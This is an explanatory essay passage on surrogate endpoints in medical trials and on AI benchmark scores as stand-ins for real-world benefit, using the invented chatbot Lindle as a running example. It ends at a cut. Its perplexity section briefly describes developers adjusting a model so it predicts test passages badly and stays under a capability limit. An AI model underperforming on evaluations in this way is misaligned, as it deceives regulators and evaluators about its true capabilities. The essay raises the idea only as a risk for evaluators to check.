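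An individual-level association comes from comparing patients who also differ in many ways besides the surrogate. Those with a high hematocrit may have been healthier to begin with, and if so, raising other patients' hematocrit would not give them the same prospects. A trial-level association comes from comparing the effects of randomly assigned treatments. A company that has improved a surrogate and wants to claim a better final outcome needs a trial-level association, because its claim is about what happens when a treatment changes the surrogate.

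To measure trial-level association, researchers collect trials that recorded both the surrogate and the final outcome. They then calculate how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome across the trials. Suppose drugs that lower a reading by 5, 10 and 15 points reduce deaths by 10%, 20% and 30%. A similar drug that lowers the reading by 12 points should then reduce deaths by about 24%.

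Patients whose tumors shrink on checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer, live longer than patients whose tumors don't. But DeMets and colleagues cite a review of 24 randomized trials in which the correlation between the drugs' effect on tumor shrinkage and their effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). The square of 0.57 is 0.32, so differences between trials in the effect on shrinkage accounted for about a third of the variation in the effect on survival. Researchers have to choose how high a correlation is good enough, because there is no natural cutoff.

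Lindle's maker would need several trials in which the programs that reduced anxiety the most on the last day also reduced it the most at six months. Showing that users who feel calm on the last day also tend to be calm six months later would not be enough, because those users may have had milder anxiety all along.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that matters and still make patients worse off. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) defines this surrogate paradox as a case where, on average, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the final outcome, yet the treatment worsens the final outcome.

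A hypothetical drug lowers a dangerous reading. Without it, 60 of every 100 patients have a high reading and 10% of them die, while 5% of those with a normal reading die. The drug brings 40 patients from high to normal, which halves their risk of death and prevents two deaths (40 × 5%). But it also causes liver damage that kills three of every 100 patients who take it.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
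|---|---|---|
| High reading | 60 patients, 10% die: 6 deaths | 20 patients, 13% die: 2.6 deaths |
| Normal reading | 40 patients, 5% die: 2 deaths | 80 patients, 8% die: 6.4 deaths |
| All 100 patients | 8 deaths | 9 deaths |

The drug prevents two deaths but causes three. In both columns, patients with normal readings still do better than patients with high ones, so a doctor who compared only patients on the drug would see nothing wrong. The drug fails Prentice's fourth condition, because patients with the same reading die more often if they take it.

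Surrogates are attractive because they allow small trials, but small trials are also the most likely to miss harm. A trial with 100 patients in each group would easily detect the drop in high readings from 60% to 20%. Researchers would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in deaths from 8% to 9%.

Lindle's reassurance could follow the same pattern, with calmer evenings during a four-week trial and more persistent anxiety after it ends.

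Surrogates can also hide a benefit. Fleming described a trial of gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder. Researchers had considered judging the drug by how well the children's blood cells killed bacteria. The drug had no effect on that measure, but it reduced serious infections by 70%.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate outcome involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats, in which one of the heart's lower chambers contracts before it has filled. People with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the usual explanation, which is that the beats can turn into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats very well. According to DeMets and colleagues,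 doctors were prescribing drugs of this type to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, though no trial had shown that the patients lived longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three of the drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. All of them first tried the drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Researchers then randomly assigned these 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate.

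The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early. In the preliminary count, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals, after an average of 10 months, as 63 of 755 and 26 of 743. The deaths had these causes:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
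|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about five extra deaths for every 100 patients in less than a year, most of them from the rhythm problems they were supposed to prevent. Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices, because nonfatal problems such as fainting were about equally common in both groups. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death, among people already at risk of dying.

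Researchers continued to test moricizine, the third drug, in a second trial. They stopped that trial early too, because patients who started the drug died more often in the first 14 days, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

Doctors later also applied the evidence of harm to patients the trial had not included. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that the trial justified a warning against flecainide after a heart attack, but objects to extending the result to people with other heart conditions. The preliminary report had called the effect in other patients unknown. Avoiding a possibly lethal drug is a reasonable precaution, but in those patients it relies on borrowed evidence, as the earlier case for the drug's benefit did.

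### How much larger effects look on surrogates

A few disasters don't show how often surrogates mislead. To look for a broader pattern, Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes*, compared 84 randomized trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 that used a final outcome. They took the trials from those published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006, and matched the two groups as closely as possible by type of illness, patients, journal and year.

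The treatment beat the control in 62% of the surrogate trials and 37% of the trials with final outcomes. For the 134 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers also compared odds ratios, in which a number below 1 means that treated patients had fewer bad outcomes. The average was 0.51 for surrogates and 0.76 for final outcomes. If 20% of untreated patients have the bad outcome, these odds ratios mean that about 11% and 16% of treated patients have it. The researchers estimated that effects were 47% larger in the surrogate trials (95% confidence interval 7% to 101%).

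The surrogate trials were smaller and more often took place at a single hospital, and both features tend to go with larger effects. After the researchers adjusted for whether a trial took place at a single hospital, the difference fell to 28% and was no longer statistically significant. When they added trials with continuous outcomes, such as a change in weight, the estimate stayed at 44%, but its interval included no difference.

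Part of the gap may be real. A treatment usually acts more directly on the surrogate than on the final outcome, so a drug may have a large effect on cholesterol and a smaller one on heart attacks, which have many other causes. The two sets of trials tested different treatments, however, so 1.47 shouldn't be used to correct every surrogate result. Ciani and colleagues consider complete failures like the rhythm drugs relatively rare. The more common error is to expect a final benefit as large as the surrogate one. They also found that only 28 of the 84 surrogate trials gave any criteria or references to show that the surrogate was valid.

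*Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* (Wallach, Ciani and colleagues, 2018) instead compared trials of the same drugs before and after approval. The FDA approved 88 new drugs based on surrogates between 2005 and 2012. For 27 of them, the researchers could match trials from before approval with later trials that used the same surrogate, giving 43 pairs. In the 12 pairs with yes-or-no surrogates, the effect was 50% larger before approval (95% confidence interval 1% to 123%). In the 31 pairs with continuous surrogates, the effects did not differ on average.

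These comparisons show whether a surrogate result repeats, but not whether it predicts patients' health. To check that, Wallach and colleagues could match only three drugs with later trials of outcomes that matter to patients, too few for a reliable average. All three had a much larger effect on the surrogate than on those outcomes. The blood pressure drug aliskiren, for example, had an odds ratio of 3.11 for improving blood pressure (above 1 is better here) but 1.22 for avoiding heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The confidence interval for the second figure is 0.55 to 2.70, so aliskiren may have prevented many such events, or caused some.

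### What happened after accelerated approval

Cancer drugs have a longer record because US law has a special route, called accelerated approval, for drugs against serious diseases. Since 1992, this route has let the FDA approve a drug on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit doesn't appear.

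*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tracks all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022, counting each approved use of a drug separately. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still awaiting a decision. Of the 102 converted, 86 were first approved because tumors shrank in enough patients.

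Of the 102 confirmatory trials for the converted uses, 34 (33%) showed a significant improvement in overall survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those (40%) showed a significant improvement. The converted uses are the more successful approvals. If the 30 withdrawn uses are included and none of them extended life, the share with a survival benefit falls to 26%.

*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024), which also included regular approvals, reports a similar figure. Researchers later tested survival for 147 of the cancer approvals between 2006 and 2023 that relied on a surrogate, and patients lived longer in 38 of them (26%). For another 130 approvals, nobody had published a randomized comparison of survival.

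A drug may still be useful even if a trial finds no significant survival benefit. The trial may have been too small to detect one, or patients in the control group may have received the drug later, which narrows the difference in survival. A drug can also delay symptoms without extending life. Tibau and colleagues rated 46 of 98 confirmatory trials as showing high benefit and 23 as showing low benefit on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that accounts for quality of life and side effects. Still, these results mean that a cancer drug approved on the basis of a surrogate outcome may extend life but shouldn't be expected to.

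### The case for surrogates

Waiting for final outcomes has drawbacks too. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster medical innovation, estimates that each extra year of a trial can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the drug's patent is running out. The delay also affects which diseases companies study. Investment in cancer research has tended to go to cancers that kill quickly, for which survival trials end sooner. One study the institute cites estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

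The strongest argument for approving drugs on surrogate outcomes is that some patients can't wait for confirmatory trials. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (December 2025), Naci, Shahzad and colleagues estimated the benefit of accelerated approval for people on Medicare, the US health insurance program for those aged 65 and over. They compared early access to drugs for 90 cancer uses, approved between 2012 and 2020, with waiting for the confirmatory trials. About 179,000 people received the drugs early and gained an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of roughly five months each.

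The gain was very unevenly distributed. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of it. Only 45% of patients took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit. Another 48% took one for a use without such a benefit, and the rest took one whose effect on survival was unknown. In the model's estimates, patients lost time in four of the 90 uses.

Early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, which is above the common US limit for good value of $100,000 to $150,000. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates come from a model that applied trial results to Medicare patients. Naci and colleagues counted no benefit from drugs without survival data or from improvements in quality of life, so they may have understated the benefit.

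Early access for a limited time is easier to defend. When the researchers assumed it lasted 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life gained. The drugs that helped most also tended to be confirmed soonest, so a long delay is a warning sign. Tibau and colleagues found that uses with a survival benefit reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others.

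### What viral load and blood pressure had in their favor

Some surrogates have proved useful. HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, let doctors judge new drugs in months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. It measures the cause of the disease directly, since the virus destroys the immune system. Fleming considered it probably reliable when a drug kept the virus undetectable for a year in people with badly damaged immune systems, but he was less sure about people who had only recently been infected. In 2015, the START trial provided final outcomes for 4,685 people whose immune systems were still strong. Serious illness or death occurred in 42 of those who began treatment at once and 96 of those who waited.

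There is even more evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate. In 2016, Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants. For each reduction of 10 points in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, strokes fell by 27% and deaths by 13%. The trials covered several classes of drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways, so the benefit is unlikely to come from a side effect of one class.

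In both cases, researchers had randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, and treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate generally had a larger effect on the outcome. For the extra heartbeats, doctors had only a correlation across patients between extra beats and the final outcome, and a plausible account of how the drugs would work. More evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats could not have made up for the lack of such trials.

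Such evidence takes a long time to assemble. Researchers began a project in 2013 to establish bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. The FDA accepted it only in December 2025, although decades of trials had already measured it. Older surrogates remain in use without the same scrutiny. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, nobody had published a meta-analysis that linked treatments' effects on the surrogate to their effects on patients. Of the other 15, only three had consistently strong links.

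### When to trust a surrogate

The medical record supports relying on a surrogate if it meets these conditions:

- **Randomized evidence on both outcomes:** several trials have measured the surrogate and the final outcome, and effects on one predict effects on the other.
- **A large enough effect:** the new treatment improves the surrogate by more than the smallest amount that predicts a real benefit. Statisticians call this amount the surrogate threshold effect, and they calculate it from a prediction interval, so it allows for differences between treatments.
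- **The same disease and stage:** the surrogate has worked in patients like those who will use the treatment. Delaying tumor growth predicts survival fairly well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.
- **Separate evidence on safety:** enough people have used the treatment for long enough to reveal harms that the surrogate would miss. The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis because it reduced relapses within a year, and doctors later linked it to a rare and often fatal brain infection.
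- **The same kind of treatment:** the new treatment works in much the same way as those in the earlier trials.

Cholesterol drugs show why the last condition matters. Statins lower LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and larger reductions predicted larger improvements in survival. In a trial of about 15,000 people, which Philip Barter and colleagues reported in 2007, everyone took a statin and half also took torcetrapib, a drug from a new class. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72%, but the researchers stopped the trial early, after 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which a cholesterol test doesn't measure.

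A surrogate can become less predictive even if the disease hasn't changed, because a new class of treatment may have effects that the old one lacked. Suppose many trials of guided internet CBT showed that lower anxiety on the last day reliably predicted lower anxiety six months later. The same last-day score might be a much weaker predictor for Lindle, which reassures its users instead of having them face their fears.

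## Benchmark scores and other stand-in measures for AI products

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, such as exam questions with known answers or programming problems that software can check. A developer can run one in hours, while a trial with patients, students or programmers takes months. A company that cites a benchmark score as evidence that its product helps people is using the score as a surrogate outcome. Like a drugmaker that cites a blood test, the company needs evidence that improving the score improves the result people care about.

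### Testing a benchmark as a surrogate

For AI, the "treatment" in a trial-level association is a change to the product, such as a newer model, different instructions or a new interface. Researchers would randomly assign users to several versions of the product and check whether the versions with higher benchmark scores also helped users more.

Suppose the maker of Lindle, the invented anxiety chatbot, switches to a language model that scores 15 points higher on a licensing exam for psychologists. The exam doesn't test whether a chatbot can persuade an anxious person to walk into a crowded shop. The maker could predict calmer users from the higher score only if earlier upgrades that raised the score had also reduced anxiety. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, make a similar point about AI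 programs that predict heart failure from electrical recordings of the heart. Even accurate predictions are a valid surrogate for a treatment's effect only if the recording also reflects how the treatment works.

Such evidence is rare because few studies measure both the benchmark and the outcome. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) explains that tests of models are large and easy to compare, but they leave out the many ways people phrase questions, interpret answers and work around a tool. Studies of users capture this variety in one workplace or group, but researchers seldom connect them to benchmark scores. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own testing program, which is meant to fill this gap.

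AI products also change faster than researchers can test them. One of the best trials of health advice, published in a journal in February 2026, used models from 2024. A single trial also usually compares only one or two versions of a product, which is too few to establish a trial-level association.

### People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots working alone with people using the same chatbots. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two scenarios. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned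 them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

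| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while chatting with a user | Relevant conditions in users' final answers (average, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| None (control group) | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Llama 3 did best when tested alone, Command R+ most often mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with users, and GPT-4o's users gave the best final answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to measure an association between solo scores and users' results. But the results give no sign that choosing the model with the best solo score would have helped users most.

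Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

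The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20% among users. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than real people did. Their scores were unrelated to how hard real people found each scenario when naming conditions, and only weakly related when choosing an action. A company that tests a health chatbot on simulated patients is therefore still using borrowed evidence about how the chatbot will perform with real people in real settings.

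The participants weren't ill, and current models are much stronger than those of 2024. The most similar later study suggests that better design can recover some of the lost information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed them about their symptoms. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average, and each of the four beat the user-led version. This is good evidence that a chatbot gets more of the information it needs when it asks questions. But Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, scored only the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses. They didn't score what users understood or did next, which is where much of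 the loss in the earlier trial occurred.

A poor test score can mislead too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which the chatbot treated more than half of emergencies as problems that could wait 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) revisited the result with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It compared exam-style prompts with messages like those a patient might write, and attributed part of the measured failure to the exam format. If real patients don't write in that format, the original test may have overstated the danger to them.

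### Better decisions without clearly better health

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured a surrogate and a final outcome in the same clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant checked their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had joined the study.

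Expert reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits, and by their ratings, officers with the assistant had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. A company could easily have advertised better care based on these ratings alone. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval was 45% lower to 8% higher.

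The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial doesn't show that better decisions are useless to patients. They calculated that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Few companies will run a trial of that size, which is another reason the value of these surrogates remains unknown.

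The officers also didn't always act on the assistant's advice. Reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 sampled outputs behind red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those visits, and the reviewers thought their choice to follow or set aside the advice was unjustified in 71.6%. As with the symptom chatbots, the quality of the advice didn't reliably predict what people did with it.

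In other cases, a capable model makes its users more accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin problems with a model's help, unaware that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy, in line with its own good performance, but some physicians also relied on it when they shouldn't have. Such an average gain supports a benefit claim better than a safety claim.

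### Practice scores and exam results

Tutoring provides the clearest example of a surrogate that moved in the opposite direction from the outcome. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

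In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced on problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Only the practice period differed between groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores in the control group and the estimated differences:

| Group | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
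|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.14 higher (48%) | 0.05 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.36 higher (127%) | No clear difference |

A school that judged GPT Base by practice scores would have bought a product that made its students worse at doing math without it. The size of the harm is uncertain: the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30% lower exam scores. GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but its large gain in practice scores led to no measurable gain on the exam.

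Practice scores can still be useful for comparing students within a group. In this trial, students with better grades from the previous year did better on both the practice problems and the exam, so a teacher could reasonably take a good practice score as a sign of a strong student. But this association between individual students' scores was not a reliable guide for comparing the tutors. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it raised their practice scores in a way that bypassed learning.

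Students' own impressions were also unreliable. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Both products would have done well on the satisfaction surveys that education companies often cite.

The exam is itself a stand-in for lasting learning, because students took it right after practicing. The models are also several generations old. GPT Base got only 51% of the practice problems right, and a current model would get nearly all of them right. A more accurate tutor could raise practice scores further without raising exam scores, because Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students using the tutor as a crutch rather than to its mistakes.

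In another experiment, quality and learning went together. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to math problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and about as much as those given the tutors' hints. The help was limited to prepared hints, which may explain why students could use it without skipping the work. However, finding no significant difference between the two kinds of hints does not show that they are "equivalent", as the title claims.

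The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) comes closer to testing the trial-level association. It found no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and studies that used GPT-4, although GPT-4 scores higher on reasoning benchmarks. The paper suggests that most classroom tasks didn't need the extra ability. But the studies differed in many other ways, and research in this area has serious weaknesses.

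### Borrowing from weak studies of ChatGPT

In 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a meta-analysis that found large benefits of ChatGPT for students' learning and higher-order thinking. The journal later retracted it over concerns about its integrity, but other papers had already cited it hundreds of times. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes the case in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a blog post that NEPC republished.

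Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and a second one, and found that most hadn't given the ChatGPT and control groups comparable teaching. If one group gets ChatGPT along with new exercises and extra feedback, and the other gets the usual lesson, nobody can tell which part made the difference. The meta-analyses also combined very different measures as "learning outcomes". Some studies may have measured how well students performed with AI help, which was misleading in the Turkish trial.

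Two broader reviews reached similar conclusions. František Bartoš and colleagues examined almost 70 meta-analyses of AI's effects on learning and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for favorable results to be published more often. Results also varied so much between studies that an average meant little. Bartoš and colleagues think it plausible that AI helps learning but consider the existing evidence too weak to guide schools. Patrick O'Neill checked a sample of meta-analyses in detail and found that none had a valid basis for its claims.

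When an AI tutoring company cites a meta-analysis like these, its product may differ from ChatGPT, and the reported effect may never have existed. Even a close match between the product and the one studied doesn't make the effect real. Pooling many flawed studies makes the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

### Programmers with AI tools

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. According to *Measuring the impact of early 2025 AI*, the programmers picked 246 tasks, most of which would take an hour or two, from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had reported that these models could solve 49% and 62%, respectively, of the problems on SWE-bench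 Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. The benchmark scores weren't false, but they don't measure the time a person spends writing instructions, waiting and correcting the result. These programmers knew their projects very well, so the slowdown may not apply to beginners or to people starting a new project.

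The result is now out of date. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten original programmers who returned (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new participants (15% less to 9% more). TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would make much faster, so their forecasts had some value.

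METR considers its new figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. As a product becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will go without it for a trial.

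The change between the two experiments is some evidence that better benchmark scores accompany better results. Between early and late 2025, models improved on programming benchmarks, and the estimate for the returning programmers moved from a slowdown to a speedup. But this comparison covers only two generations of tools, and the selection problems make the size of the change uncertain.

METR has also tested the benchmark more directly. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that, for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for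 inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

The AI systems, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would, and METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on their ability. daily.dev's summary, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, adds that quality may have risen more slowly than benchmark scores, though the evidence for this is weaker. A growing gap would be harder to correct for than a constant one, because each new point on the benchmark would represent a smaller gain in quality than the last. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that some tests check for one particular solution and so reject others that work.

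### Three questions to ask about a benchmark

A buyer or regulator who has only a benchmark score can still check how far it supports the seller's claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, suggests asking exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the evidence connects the two.

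They apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are so hard that experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. A high score could support claims of very different breadth:

| Claim about the model | How well GPQA supports it |
|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly supported |
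| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences | Needs tests in more fields and with open-ended questions |
| It has general reasoning ability | Largely unsupported |

To support the third claim, a developer would need tests of several types of reasoning, including reasoning outside science, and evidence that GPQA scores correlate with scores on other established tests. The guide also covers fairness and what happens when people act on a score.

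Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. The framework is better at exposing exaggerated claims than at establishing that a product helps. Even a broad benchmark that correlates with other good tests could fail as a surrogate. If Lindle's maker advertised "expert help with anxiety" on the basis of a psychology exam, the three questions would be enough to reject the claim. Testing Lindle on thousands of realistic conversations would match the claim much more closely, but the maker would still need to know whether better conversations reduced anxiety.

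### Average success and reliability

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right, but a user may need it to be right every time. Suppose two health chatbots each answer 90% of questions correctly. The first always gets the same 90 out of 100 right, while the second has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time someone asks it. If users ask each question five times, the first chatbot will get 90% of the questions right every time, but the second will do so for about 59% (0.9⁵). The first chatbot's maker could also warn users away from the topics where it fails.

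Researchers can repeat each question to see whether a model's errors are spread evenly or concentrated on certain questions. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base each of their 57 practice problems ten times. Its error rate varied widely from problem to problem, so its average of 51% correct was a poor guide to its performance on any particular problem.

The difference between average success and reliability matters most for safety claims and long conversations. If Lindle replied suitably to 97% of messages and its errors were independent, only about 54% of 20-message conversations would have no unsuitable replies.

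### Perplexity as a measure of capability

A surrogate such as perplexity could also help regulators or developers decide when a model is powerful enough to need stricter safeguards, though it would raise the same questions as any other surrogate.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

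exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers already use the measure in training, and it usually improves steadily as they train larger models on more text. It also takes little computation and doesn't run out of hard questions as an exam does.

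But skill at predicting text is different from skill at other work. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other work. Perplexity, which measures text prediction, is therefore a poor marker of human ability.

A limit on perplexity could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful. The cholesterol drug torcetrapib exposed a similar weakness in a stand-in measure used in medicine.

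Developers might also manipulate the measure. Companies usually benefit from better benchmark scores, but under a limit on capability they would benefit from worse ones. A developer might, for example, adjust a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other abilities. An outside evaluator would have to check for this, much as drug regulators inspect the laboratories that run blood tests.

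Developers could test whether perplexity is a useful surrogate by comparing it with performance on dangerous tasks across many models, including models with very different amounts of reinforcement learning. If the relationship held across training methods, perplexity could serve as an early warning that a new model needs closer testing. If it held only among models trained in the same way, a developer could get around a limit on perplexity by changing how it trains its models.

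## Arguing from how a product is supposed to work

A company with no trial and no relevant benchmark score can still explain why its product should work. The maker of an AI tutor might argue that spaced practice and feedback help people learn, that its tutor provides both, and that pupils who use it will therefore learn more. Inferring a product's effect from the steps by which it works is called mechanistic reasoning. Many products sold as "based on research" rely on it, as do the logic models behind ESSA's Tier 4. Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much such reasoning is worth.

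### Mechanism, evidence and inference

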